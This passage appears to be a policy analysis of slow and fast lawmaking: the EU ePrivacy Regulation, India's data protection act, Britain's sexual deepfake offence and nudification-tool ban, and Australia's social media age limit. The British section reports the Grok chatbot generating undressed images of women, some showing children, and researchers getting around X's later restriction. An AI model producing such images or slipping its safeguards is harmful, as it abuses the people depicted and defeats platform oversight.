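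Individual sectors then made narrower demands. Newspaper publishers objected in a 2017 open letter that browser settings would let the few firms that make browsers control readers' consent. Advertisers opposed the ban on cookie walls. Telecoms companies asked for permission to reuse metadata for purposes compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, as the GDPR allows with other personal data.

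Each of these groups got something it had asked for in the Council's text. Governments deleted the article on browser settings and only encouraged software makers to offer such settings. They accepted cookie walls under conditions, and added a passage suggesting that an advertising-funded newspaper might treat advertising cookies as necessary to its service if readers had accepted them. They also allowed the reuse of metadata.

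Industry lost other arguments, and the regulation still covered messaging apps and required consent for tracking. In November 2020 the German presidency dropped a proposal to let companies process metadata on the basis of their own "legitimate interest", according to Agence Europe's *German Presidency of EU Council adjusts its proposals on online privacy*.

A match between a demand and a text does not prove that lobbying produced the wording. Governments had their own reasons to protect national newspapers and phone companies, and the mandate mentions using metadata to monitor epidemics, a pressing concern in February 2021.

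The most direct evidence of intent to delay the ePrivacy Regulation is in an antitrust complaint against Google by Texas and other states, parts of which a US court unsealed in October 2021. The complaint quotes an internal Google document from 2019 that claims success in slowing and delaying the regulation, and describes working behind the scenes with other companies. This shows that Google wanted delay and believed it had helped to cause it, but the company may have overstated its influence, since lobbyists have reason to take credit for a deadlock.

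Campaigners claim more than the documents show. *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, blames "relentless pressure" from advertising technology firms, telecoms companies and some member states. It cites no documents and seems to infer the cause from the outcome and from who benefited. The European Parliament's *Achtung des Privatlebens und Schutz personenbezogener Daten in der elektronischen Kommunikation* (2017) records Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat who became Parliament's chief negotiator, telling the chamber in October 2017 that some industry lobbyists had spread myths or lies. The record is good evidence that she thought so, but she was a party to the dispute.

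### The withdrawal and what survived

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, about ten weeks after new commissioners took office. Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally.... Dead* quotes the Commission's reasons, which were that there was "no foreseeable agreement" and that newer technology and legislation had made the text outdated. The deadlock matters more, because the text had become outdated largely because Parliament and the Council had not agreed, and the Commission could have updated it if it had expected them to agree.

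The same programme dropped the AI Liability Directive (see "What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments").

heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive* collected reactions. Sippel called the withdrawal a missed opportunity. Bitkom, a German technology industry association, welcomed it but still wanted a leaner replacement. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, thought a new start made sense after so long. He suggested letting sites collect truly anonymous statistics without consent, in return for a duty to respect automatic signals from browsers.

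The 2002 Directive remains in force. It has covered messaging apps since December 2020, because a separate telecoms law widened a definition it relies on, so one of the Commission's main aims took effect without the regulation. Messaging companies then needed a temporary exception to keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse material. In July 2026 the Council moved to extend that exception until April 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted its position at first reading to extend Regulation 2021/1232* (2026).

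### The cookie rules return in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that amends several digital laws at once. ("What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments" covers a companion bill on delays to the AI Act.) The Omnibus would move the Directive's rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission wanted to end differences in national enforcement and reduce the number of consent requests. The bill leaves the Directive's core rules on confidential communications unchanged, so it does not revive the 2017 plans for message content and metadata.

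Websites would have had to respect a choice a person made once in the browser, much as Schrems had suggested. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France opposed this and warned of harm to the European economy. Civil society groups had urged governments to keep the browser signals in a June letter published by Check My Ads (2026).

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. It struck out both new cookie articles, including the one on browser signals. Its 2021 mandate had also dropped the 2017 plan for browser settings. The Council's version keeps the Directive's consent rule but lists six purposes that need no consent, such as audience measurement and advertising matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. The Commission had proposed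 six, and Germany wanted three.

Denmark had complained in June that the accumulated changes left little simplification, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Even so, the Council took only 11 months to reach this position, compared with four years for the earlier one.

Parliament is now moving more slowly than the Council. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by October. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues cannot begin until it does.

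## India's data protection act and the rules that followed

European governments wanted the ePrivacy Regulation to allow them access to phone records, but they had to bargain for it with an elected Parliament. India's government faced weaker resistance. It commissioned a data protection bill in July 2017, weeks before the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy, and its party held a majority in the lower house throughout the drafting. Enacting a law still took six years. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023 is much shorter than the 2018 draft it developed from, and it leaves the state much freer to use people's data. Companies will not have to follow its main duties until May 2027.

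### The privacy judgment

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, the programme that gives residents of India an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The government's lawyers argued that the constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. On 24 August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously held that it does. Under the judgment, the state may still intrude on privacy, but it needs a law that permits the intrusion, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim.

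During the hearings, the government showed the judges its order of 31 July, which appointed a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a former judge of the court, to suggest a draft bill. This section measures the delay from that date. The judges left the design of the law to this process and wrote that they expected the government to follow it through, but they set no deadline.

### Five texts in five years

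PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* gives the dates of the main steps. Srikrishna's committee reported in July 2018 and attached a draft that borrowed heavily from the EU's GDPR. The government introduced its own version in December 2019, after a general election, and Parliament referred it to a joint committee of both houses.

The joint committee worked through the pandemic. In July 2021 its chair left to become a minister, and the government also replaced the minister for information technology. The committee reported that December, proposing 81 amendments to the 98-clause bill and making 12 broader recommendations. It wanted the law to cover non-personal data, such as anonymous traffic statistics, and to treat some social media platforms as publishers.

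Ashwini Vaishnaw, the new minister, withdrew the bill in August 2022, after Parliament had spent more than two and a half years on it. He cited the number of amendments and recommendations, and said the government was working on a comprehensive legal framework. His ministry published a much shorter draft that November and introduced a revised bill in August 2023, which Parliament passed in about a week. The lower house approved it on 7 August and the upper house on 9 August, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, and the president signed it two days later.

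The 81 amendments are evidence that the subject was hard to legislate on, but they don't fully explain the withdrawal. A government with a majority could have accepted some, rejected the others and passed the bill.

### What the 2023 Act left out

| | Srikrishna draft, 2018 | Government bill, 2019 | Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for the state | Security agencies exempt from most duties only under a law made by Parliament, and only where necessary and proportionate | Government could exempt any of its agencies by an order with written reasons, subject to safeguards it would prescribe | Government can exempt any state body by notification, with no duty to give reasons or set safeguards |
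| Regulator | An authority whose selectors the Chief Justice, or another Supreme Court judge, would lead | An authority whose selectors were all senior civil servants | A board that the government appoints for renewable two-year terms |
| Storage in India | A copy of nearly all personal data, and "critical" data only in India | A copy of sensitive data, and critical data only in India | No general duty, but the government can block transfers to countries it names |
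| Compensation | Yes, for harm caused by a breach of the law | Yes | None |

The 2018 rule on state exemptions would have been hard to meet, because India's main intelligence agencies have no statute of their own. Srikrishna's committee urged Parliament to pass one. The government's 2019 bill dropped the rule and let ministers grant exemptions by order, and Srikrishna warned that the bill could turn India into an "Orwellian state".

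The Act does not apply to any state body that the government names in the interests of, for example, national security or public order (Indian Kanoon, *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). In *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), the law firm ELP calls this a "regulatory vacuum" because a person whose data such a body holds has no rights under the Act and cannot go to the regulator. State bodies that remain under the Act are exempt from some duties to erase data. The government may also exempt any organisation, public or private, from any provision during the Act's first five years.

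Vaishnaw defended the exemptions in 2023 by asking whether the government should have to seek consent after an earthquake, or the police from a suspect. Nobody had proposed requiring consent in those cases, and the 2018 draft already allowed the state to act without it in disasters and criminal investigations. The later texts removed the requirement that Parliament first define the agencies' powers.

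The regulator also has a smaller role. The 2018 authority could have written codes and regulations for each industry, whereas the Data Protection Board can investigate breaches and impose penalties, and the ministry writes the rules. The Press Information Bureau calls the Board independent in the government's official summary, *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). Creating a regulator by law is usually believed to secure its independence, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, expects the Act to be an exception. The doubt is reasonable, because if a ministry leaked citizens' records, the case would go to people who depend on the government for reappointment every two years.

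Suppose a hospital's careless security lets criminals copy a patient's HIV test and blackmail him. Under the 2018 draft, he could have claimed compensation from the hospital. Under the Act, the Board can fine the hospital up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, but the money goes to the government and he receives nothing. The Act also repeals a section of India's Information Technology Act that lets people claim compensation from companies that negligently fail to protect sensitive data. These changes benefit any company or ministry that holds personal data. The official summary lists the penalties but doesn't mention compensation.

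Large companies also gained from the change in penalties. The 2018 draft capped the highest fines at a fixed sum or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The Act has only fixed maximums, and the highest, 2.5 billion rupees, is a small amount for a global platform.

Some of the cuts made sense. The Act has 44 sections, fewer than half the number of clauses in the 2019 bill. It drops the separate rules for sensitive data, and the government says its plain language and simple structure help small businesses. But a short law could still have included a right to compensation, or a requirement to give written reasons for an exemption.

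### Who wanted the changes

Foreign opposition best explains why successive bills loosened the rules on data localisation, the duty to store data inside the country. Companies that run one worldwide system would have had to pay for separate servers in India. Two US senators, John Cornyn and Mark Warner, asked Prime Minister Narendra Modi in October 2018 to soften the policy, and American trade officials treated it as a barrier to trade. Indian businesses were divided. Start-ups that rented foreign cloud services faced extra costs, while Mukesh Ambani, who runs the conglomerate Reliance, argued that Indians should control India's data.

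Foreign firms won only in part, because ministers gave up data localisation as a general rule but kept the power to bring it back for particular kinds of data. The 2025 rules let the government order large companies to keep specified categories of data in India, a provision that global technology companies were watching closely, according to Stocktwits' *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025). The central bank's 2018 order to store payments data in India also survives the Act.

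The state's own interest, not foreign pressure, explains the exemptions for state bodies and the weaker regulator. The government dropped the requirement for an Act of Parliament in the first text it wrote itself, before the joint committee had met. Several opposition members of that committee dissented over the exemption clause, and the next bill broadened it. Companies had little reason to care whether the police were exempt. No public document records ministers' motives, so this explanation remains an inference from who wrote the changes and who benefited. Security exemptions are normal, and the GDPR does not cover national security, but a government can protect secret investigations and still give reasons to an independent reviewer.

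The same interest explains the delay less well, since the 2019 bill already contained a broad exemption and the government could have passed it. But the state lost very little by waiting, because the data rules in force since 2011 apply to companies and not to public bodies.

Much of the delay came from trying to write one law for banks, hospitals, schools, shops and ministries. The joint committee made this harder by asking for the law to cover more subjects. The 2023 Act is short partly because it left matters such as the form of a consent notice and the handling of children's data to later rules. The ministry did not publish draft rules until January 2025, 17 months after the Act and seven months after another general election. It then received 6,915 comments and published the final rules that November.

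### What binds in December 2026

The Act lets the government choose different starting dates for different provisions and sets no final deadline. Legality Simplified's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* sets out the schedule it chose. The rules creating the Board took effect immediately in November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies that run a single platform where people can give, review or withdraw consent, began a year later. The rules on notices, security, breaches and individuals' requests take effect 18 months after the first rules, on 13 May 2027 according to Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The 2011 rules remain in force until then, as Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* explains.

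If the government keeps to that date, the main duties will bind companies nine years and nine months after it commissioned the bill and three years and nine months after enactment. The wait after enactment will have been longer than the joint committee and the withdrawal took together.

Companies that want to become consent managers must apply to the Board, but the Board may not be ready for them, a question Verma (2026) raises in *DPDP Dilemma*. The government announced on 14 November 2026 that companies could apply (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). The ministry had invited applications for the Board's chairperson and four members on 6 May, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not settled the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

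Section 44(3) of the Act, one of the few provisions with practical effect so far, helps public bodies withhold information. It amends India's Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens demand records from those bodies. The government brought the section into force in November 2025, 18 months ahead of the duties the Act places on companies.

### The challenge in the Supreme Court

When someone requested personal information, such as the attendance record of a local doctor on the public payroll, officials could previously refuse if it had no relationship to any public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without justification. They also had to consider whether a larger public interest justified disclosure. The amended clause exempts any "information which relates to personal information". The Srikrishna draft would also have narrowed this part of the law, but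 it required officials to weigh the harm to the person against the public interest.

Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for the right to information, asked the Supreme Court on 2 February 2026 to strike down the amendment, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). He also challenges the state exemptions, the government's power to demand information from companies, and the way it selects the Board. His petition relies on the constitution's guarantees of equality, free expression and personal liberty. Journalists and other campaigners have filed similar cases. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* describes one, by Geeta Sheshu and another petitioner, which argues that the Act retreats from the Puttaswamy judgment and the Srikrishna report. It objects to the missing compensation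 and the Board's dependence on the government, among other things.

The government defends the amendment with the same 2017 judgment, in which nine judges recognised a right to privacy against the state. In its official summary, it argues that the amendment gives effect to that right, although the amendment also helps the state refuse requests about its own employees. It adds that another clause still allows a public body to release information when the public interest outweighs the harm. This is a partial answer, because the clause permits officials to disclose but, according to the petitioners, does not replace the safeguards Parliament removed.

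On 16 February the court agreed to hear the cases and referred them to a larger bench, but made clear that it would not suspend the Act (Jain, 2026, *Some Creases To Be Ironed Out*). Three judges sat that day, and three were still hearing the cases in August and October. In August, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could prohibit disclosure of all digital personal information or had to take a proportionate approach (Roy, *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*).

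In October an association of 21 news publishers joined the challenge, including companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, two of India's largest conglomerates. Roy and Chatterjee, in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, report that the publishers complain the Act contains no exemption for journalism. Reporters might have to ask the subjects of an investigation for consent, or erase what they had found. The 2018 draft and the 2019 bill exempted journalism. The court again refused to suspend the law without first hearing the government, and scheduled a hearing for 17 November. Unless it intervenes before 13 May 2027, the state's exemptions will take effect on the same day as the companies' duties.

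## Britain's offence of creating sexual deepfakes

In April 2024 a Conservative minister promised to make it a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without that person's consent. Labour put a similar promise in its manifesto that June. The offence needed no regulator or code of practice, and almost nobody openly opposed it, yet it did not take effect until 6 February 2026, nearly 22 months after the first promise. Unlike India's government, which published a timetable for the duties it postponed, British ministers left the offence on the statute book for seven months without a starting date. They set one within days of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X.

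### Three bills for one offence

In a July 2022 report, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed punishing people who take or share intimate images without consent, including those who share deepfakes. It did not recommend an offence of making a deepfake and keeping it private. Parliament dealt with sharing in the Online Safety Act 2023. By early 2024, it was illegal to share a fake nude of a colleague, or threaten to, but not to make one.

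Laura Farris, the minister for victims, promised to close that gap on 16 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024), people who made the images "maliciously and without consent" would face an unlimited fine. The BBC's *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence* mentioned only the lack of consent, and many readers probably thought the offence would require nothing more. Refuge (2024), a charity for victims of domestic abuse, welcomed the promise but worried about how the police would enforce the offence.

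The government planned to add the offence to the Criminal Justice Bill, which was already in the Commons. Five weeks later Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill lapsed. Labour's manifesto promised in one sentence to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes and to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models (see "Britain's promised law on the most powerful AI models").

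In September 2024 Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced her own bill in the Lords rather than wait for the new government. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless ministers give it parliamentary time, and ministers preferred to write their own legislation. On 7 January 2025 Alex Davies-Jones, Labour's minister for victims, announced that the offence would go into the Crime and Policing Bill "when parliamentary time allows".

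Owen then used a faster route, an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about data protection and digital identity but was already well advanced in the Lords. The government tabled a rival amendment to the same bill. It had not mentioned this plan two weeks earlier, so her pressure probably explains the change. The change saved a lot of time, because the Crime and Policing Bill did not become law until April 2026, ten months after the data bill.

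### Consent alone, or motive as well

UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, an amendment paper of 22 January 2025, prints both drafts. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister in the Lords, proposed to make it an offence to create a sexual image of someone without consent if the maker either intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for their own or another person's sexual gratification. Owen's draft required no particular motive, only that the person had made the image intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent.

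Suppose a 20-year-old student uploads a holiday photo of a woman on his course to a website that turns it into a realistic nude image of her. He shows it to nobody, but a flatmate sees it on his laptop and tells her. He tells the police that he only wanted to see whether the software worked.

A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a woman might say he only wanted to try out a website. Under Ponsonby's draft, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wanted to humiliate her or that the image was for someone's sexual pleasure. Magistrates could infer this from the picture and his browsing history, and many would, but they would have to acquit him if they thought his story might be true. Under Owen's draft, prosecutors would not have to prove why he made the image. He would be guilty unless he could prove he had a reasonable excuse, and wanting to try out a website would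 be a weak excuse.

A motive test would limit the offence to people who make sexual deepfakes to cause harm or for their own sexual pleasure. The test has some merit, because criminal law seldom punishes people for what they make at home and show to nobody. But the person depicted loses control of their image whatever the maker's motive, and only the maker knows what that motive was.

The government also treated real photographs and deepfakes inconsistently. In both the April 2024 and January 2025 announcements, it planned to criminalise taking a real intimate photograph without consent, whatever the motive, with further offences for people who act from one of the two motives. A student who hid a camera out of curiosity would have been guilty, but one who made a deepfake out of curiosity would not. Davies-Jones's announcement, *Government crackdown on explicit deepfakes*, said there was "no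 excuse" for making a deepfake of someone without consent, but fifteen days later the government's draft required more than lack of consent.

Owen won the argument. On 5 February, two weeks after the rival drafts appeared, the Lords approved a text based on consent, according to Digital Policy Alert. That text became section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

| | Ponsonby's draft | Owen's draft | Section 138 |
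|---|---|---|---|
| Must prosecutors prove a motive? | Yes | No | No |
| Asking someone else to make the image | No specific offence | An offence | An offence, even if nobody makes the image |
| Reasonable-excuse defence | None | Yes, if the accused proves it | Yes, if the accused proves it |
| Heaviest penalty | Fine | Prison, up to the limit for minor offences | Prison, up to the limit for minor offences |
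| Deadline for prosecution | The usual six months from the offence | Six months from when the victim finds out | Six months from when prosecutors have enough evidence, and at most three years from the offence |

Section 138 is tougher than the promise of April 2024, which proposed a fine as the penalty and required malice. It also covers more images than Ponsonby's draft, which applied to sexual acts and exposed genitals or breasts. The Act uses the broader definition from the sharing offences, under which a person covered only by underwear counts as exposed. It is less clear whether that definition covers bikinis, because people ordinarily wear them in public.

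Owen's draft was better for victims on one point. If a woman discovers in 2030 that an acquaintance made a fake nude of her in 2026, prosecutors cannot charge him with making it under section 138. Owen's draft would have given them six months to do so.

### The reasonable-excuse defence and human rights

The Act does not define a reasonable excuse. The defence could protect a researcher who builds a tool for detecting deepfakes, or a journalist who shows how easily a website produces them, although both could usually find a volunteer to depict. Offenders will also try to use it, such as by calling the image a joke or a work of art. The Act therefore requires the Secretary of State to review the defence and report to Parliament within two years of the section taking effect, which means by February 2028.

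The defence is also relevant to whether the offence is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The offence restricts what people may make in private and, in some cases, what they may express. The Convention permits such restrictions if they are proportionate to a legitimate aim, and this one aims to protect the private life of the person pictured. Two criminal lawyers, Ronson and Grewal, expect little difficulty because they think the offence does not restrict satire, political speech or art.

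That is mostly right, since the offence covers only images that look like photographs or film, not paintings or obvious cartoons. But section 138 contains no exception for satire, so someone who made a realistic fake nude of a prime minister to mock him would have to rely on the defence. Whether the offence complies with the Convention therefore probably depends largely on that defence.

The law also requires the accused to prove their excuse, which is in tension with the presumption of innocence. British courts have sometimes interpreted similar clauses as requiring the accused only to produce some evidence of an excuse, which prosecutors must then disprove, and they may do the same here.

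### Seven months without a starting date

The data bill did not leave Parliament until 11 June 2025 because the two Houses spent the last weeks arguing over whether AI companies should disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The deepfake clause was not part of that argument. The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June, but the clause, now section 138, could not take effect until ministers made regulations.

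In early July a member of the Lords asked when the government would bring section 138 into force. Two weeks later the Ministry of Justice replied that the government would do so "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025), but gave no date or reason. That month the government also published a plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, to commence the Act in four stages. The plan was not a complete list, but it included a register of underground pipes and cables and did not mention deepfakes. Ministers made four sets of commencement regulations under the Act before making the set that covered section 138.

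New offences do need some preparation, because police forces have to brief officers and courts have to update their systems. The government normally leaves at least two months after Royal Assent, which would explain the delay over the summer of 2025 but not in the autumn.

Later events make it even less likely that the need to prepare explains the delay. When ministers decided to act in January 2026, they gave the police and courts 22 days' notice. Officials may have finished most of the work by then, but if so, the offence needed only a signature to take effect. Ministers also don't always wait until the police have guidance. The Home Office published its police guidance on a related ban, on the tools that make these images, more than three months after that ban took effect.

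Ronson and Grewal write that the government has offered no meaningful justification for the delay, and they think the most plausible explanation is "political hesitation" by ministers anxious to keep Britain attractive to AI companies. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful because section 138 punishes individuals and costs AI companies almost nothing. A government that wanted to spare the industry would have had more reason to delay the ban on tools, but it brought that ban into force about two months after enactment.

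Divided responsibility seems more likely to me than a wish to please industry, though the public record does not settle it.

The technology ministry was in charge of the Act and published the commencement plan, but the Ministry of Justice was responsible for section 138 and had to sign the order. When one ministry is responsible for an offence in another's Act, both can easily neglect it. Nobody outside government could force either ministry to act faster.

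Neglect of this kind can last for decades. Section 138 sets two maximum prison terms, six months and 51 weeks. The longer one applies only after ministers bring into force a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which they had still not done when Parliament passed section 138 in 2025.

### Grok and the new timetable

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of cases, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Some of the images showed children.

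Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The same day, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the Commons that the creation offence would come into force that week, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* reports. She also promised to make it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would oblige platforms to take proactive steps against such images. Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

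Three days after Kendall's statement, Davies-Jones, who had announced the offence a year earlier, signed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. The order is one sentence long, apart from its title and citation, and brought the offence into force on 6 February, three weeks later than Kendall had suggested. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked why the government had taken so long.

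The offence was now receiving more attention, but its text and the arguments for it had not changed since June. Because criminal offences do not apply retroactively, people who asked Grok to undress women during the December and January wave could not be prosecuted for the new offence, although those who shared the results could still face the older sharing offence. If ministers had kept to their two-month norm, the new offence would have been in force four months before the wave began.

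### What section 138 covers, and what it leaves out

The offence applies to people who create an intimate image and people who request one. Accepting an offer to make an image counts as a request, and the maker can be anywhere in the world. Courts can take away the phone or laptop that holds the image. The offence does not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland, whose governments are considering their own offences, according to SWGfL, an online safety charity.

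Section 138 does not apply to companies merely because they supply the software. It contains no rule on what AI image services may offer, although the privacy association IAPP described it as one. A company whose system responds automatically to a stranger's prompt probably does not intentionally create an image of the particular woman depicted. The American federal law of 2025 also focuses on publication (see "Two promises that became law quickly").

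The offence will be hard to enforce even against individuals. Ronson and Grewal point out that police need the platform's records to prove who typed a prompt and may never learn of an image its maker keeps private. Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* adds that many of the women the charity supports get an inadequate response when they report such offences.

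### The ban on nudification tools

In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, the government announced a ban on nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It tabled the clause in February 2026. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban would target those who design, supply and profit from the tools instead of those who use them.

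The ban became section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and took effect on 29 June, about six months after the government announced it. It criminalises making or supplying anything, including a program or an online service, that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating intimate images of people. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years, far longer than a user faces, and directors who consent to the offence are also liable.

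The ban clearly covers an app that advertises its ability to undress anyone. As Onwurah warned in January, it is less clear whether it covers Grok, because most people use Grok for other things. The ministers' letter lists AI models and bots among the tools the ban would cover, and the test allows a court to consider all the circumstances, which might include a company's failure to act after learning what users were doing. A general chatbot with reasonable safeguards would probably fall outside the ban. The police had no guidance on the ban until the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October. In the EU, a ban on nudification apps under the AI Act began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

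Other offences in the Crime and Policing Act have had to wait, including two that no scandal had sped up. The consent-only offence of taking a real intimate photograph, which Farris promised on the same day as the deepfake offence, was still not in force in late July 2026, and a ban on tools for generating images of child sexual abuse was not in force in late August.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

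Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act as a platform that carries users' posts. It has no equivalent case against xAI, which it decided on 3 February was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers extend the online safety rules to AI services by regulation, as Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* explains, so closing this gap also depends on secondary legislation.

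Ofcom welcomed X's announcement in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. But AI Forensics found ways around the restriction, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the subjects had not consented. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts of their own.

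Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could open pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok, which X corrected. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties to protect children without making findings on them. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X could be fined and, in the most serious cases, a court could order the site blocked in Britain. Before imposing a fine, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply. In October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued one, and it promised only a further update before the end of the year.

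## Two promises that became law quickly

Two promises made in 2024 moved faster than Britain's deepfake offence, which sat unused for seven months because no minister had set a starting date. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a minimum age for social media accounts. Parliament passed the law by the end of November, and it took effect for platforms on 10 December 2025. In the United States, two senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 to make platforms remove intimate images shared without consent, and President Donald Trump signed it in May 2025. Both laws raised free-speech objections and difficult drafting questions, as the slower ones did, so they help test whether such problems are enough to stall a law.

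### Eight days in the Australian Parliament

The opposition Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, had promised an age limit first. In June 2024 its leader, Peter Dutton, committed to a limit of 16 and called it a top priority for his first 100 days in office, according to Coleman's *Social Media Age Limit Laws Pass Parliament*. An election was due by May 2025, and both main parties wanted the credit. Elections stopped bills in Britain and Canada, but this one probably sped up the Australian bill.

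The government introduced the bill on Thursday 21 November 2024, and the Senate sent it to the Environment and Communications Legislation Committee the same day. The committee asked the public for submissions of one or two pages by Friday, held its only hearing on Monday and had to report on Tuesday. It based its summary of opinion on the written submissions because it did not yet have a transcript of the hearing. Almost everyone who wrote in objected to the timetable. The House of Representatives passed the bill on Wednesday by 101 votes to 13, the Senate passed an amended version on Thursday by 34 to 19, and the House accepted the amendments on Friday.

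Coalition senator Matt Canavan complained that the bill was handled with "a haste not befitting its radical and unprecedented nature" in his *Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan* (2024). The government's account, the Australian Labor Party's *Social media reforms to protect our kids online pass Parliament* (2024), describes extensive consultation with parents, young people, experts and industry. Both can be true, because people had discussed the idea for months, but the public first saw the bill's text on the day it was introduced.

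Even this inquiry improved the bill. The committee recommended limits on platforms' demands for identity documents, and the final law requires platforms to offer a reasonable alternative to government identification for proving age.

A joint committee on social media had just reached a different conclusion after a slower inquiry. It had received 220 submissions and held ten public hearings, and none of its 12 recommendations supported a minimum age, as FST's *Joint committee stops short of recommending social media age ban* reported. The committee preferred a statutory duty of care, according to Muscat (2024) in *Parliamentary inquiry finds social media age ban is not the answer*. The government introduced the age limit three days after the committee reported.

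Parliament's human rights committee reported on 27 November, the day the House voted, which was too late to affect the bill. Although a Labor MP chaired it, the committee found a "significant risk" that the bill limited rights too far and doubted that the limits were proportionate, according to AAP's *Parliament set to pass social media ban for under 16s*. The committee can only advise, and Australia has no national bill of rights. Google and Meta asked Parliament to wait for the results of a government trial of age-checking technology. Neither the rights objections nor the companies' lobbying delayed the bill, which both main parties wanted.

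### What Parliament left for later

The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts but does not define those steps. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published guidance on them in September 2025. The Act's definition of a social media platform is broad enough to include many messaging apps and games, so the minister had to make rules exempting some of them.

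The law left so much open that YouTube, one of the most popular services among Australian children, came under the age limit without a vote on that question. When MPs voted on the law, the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, planned to exempt YouTube because schools use it. In July 2025 her successor, Anika Wells, followed the regulator's advice and included it.

The technology trial's findings came out nine months after Parliament voted, so they could still inform the guidance but could not help MPs decide whether a ban was workable.

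Britain and India also left important terms to secondary legislation, and years of delay followed. Australia avoided such delays because its Act had to take effect within 12 months of Royal Assent. The minister used all 12 months, and the date stayed the same despite an election and a change of minister.

### The first year of the age limit

In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. By December Meta was reporting 1.5 million affected teenage accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. These totals count accounts, so a child who had several may be counted more than once, and may have opened another since.

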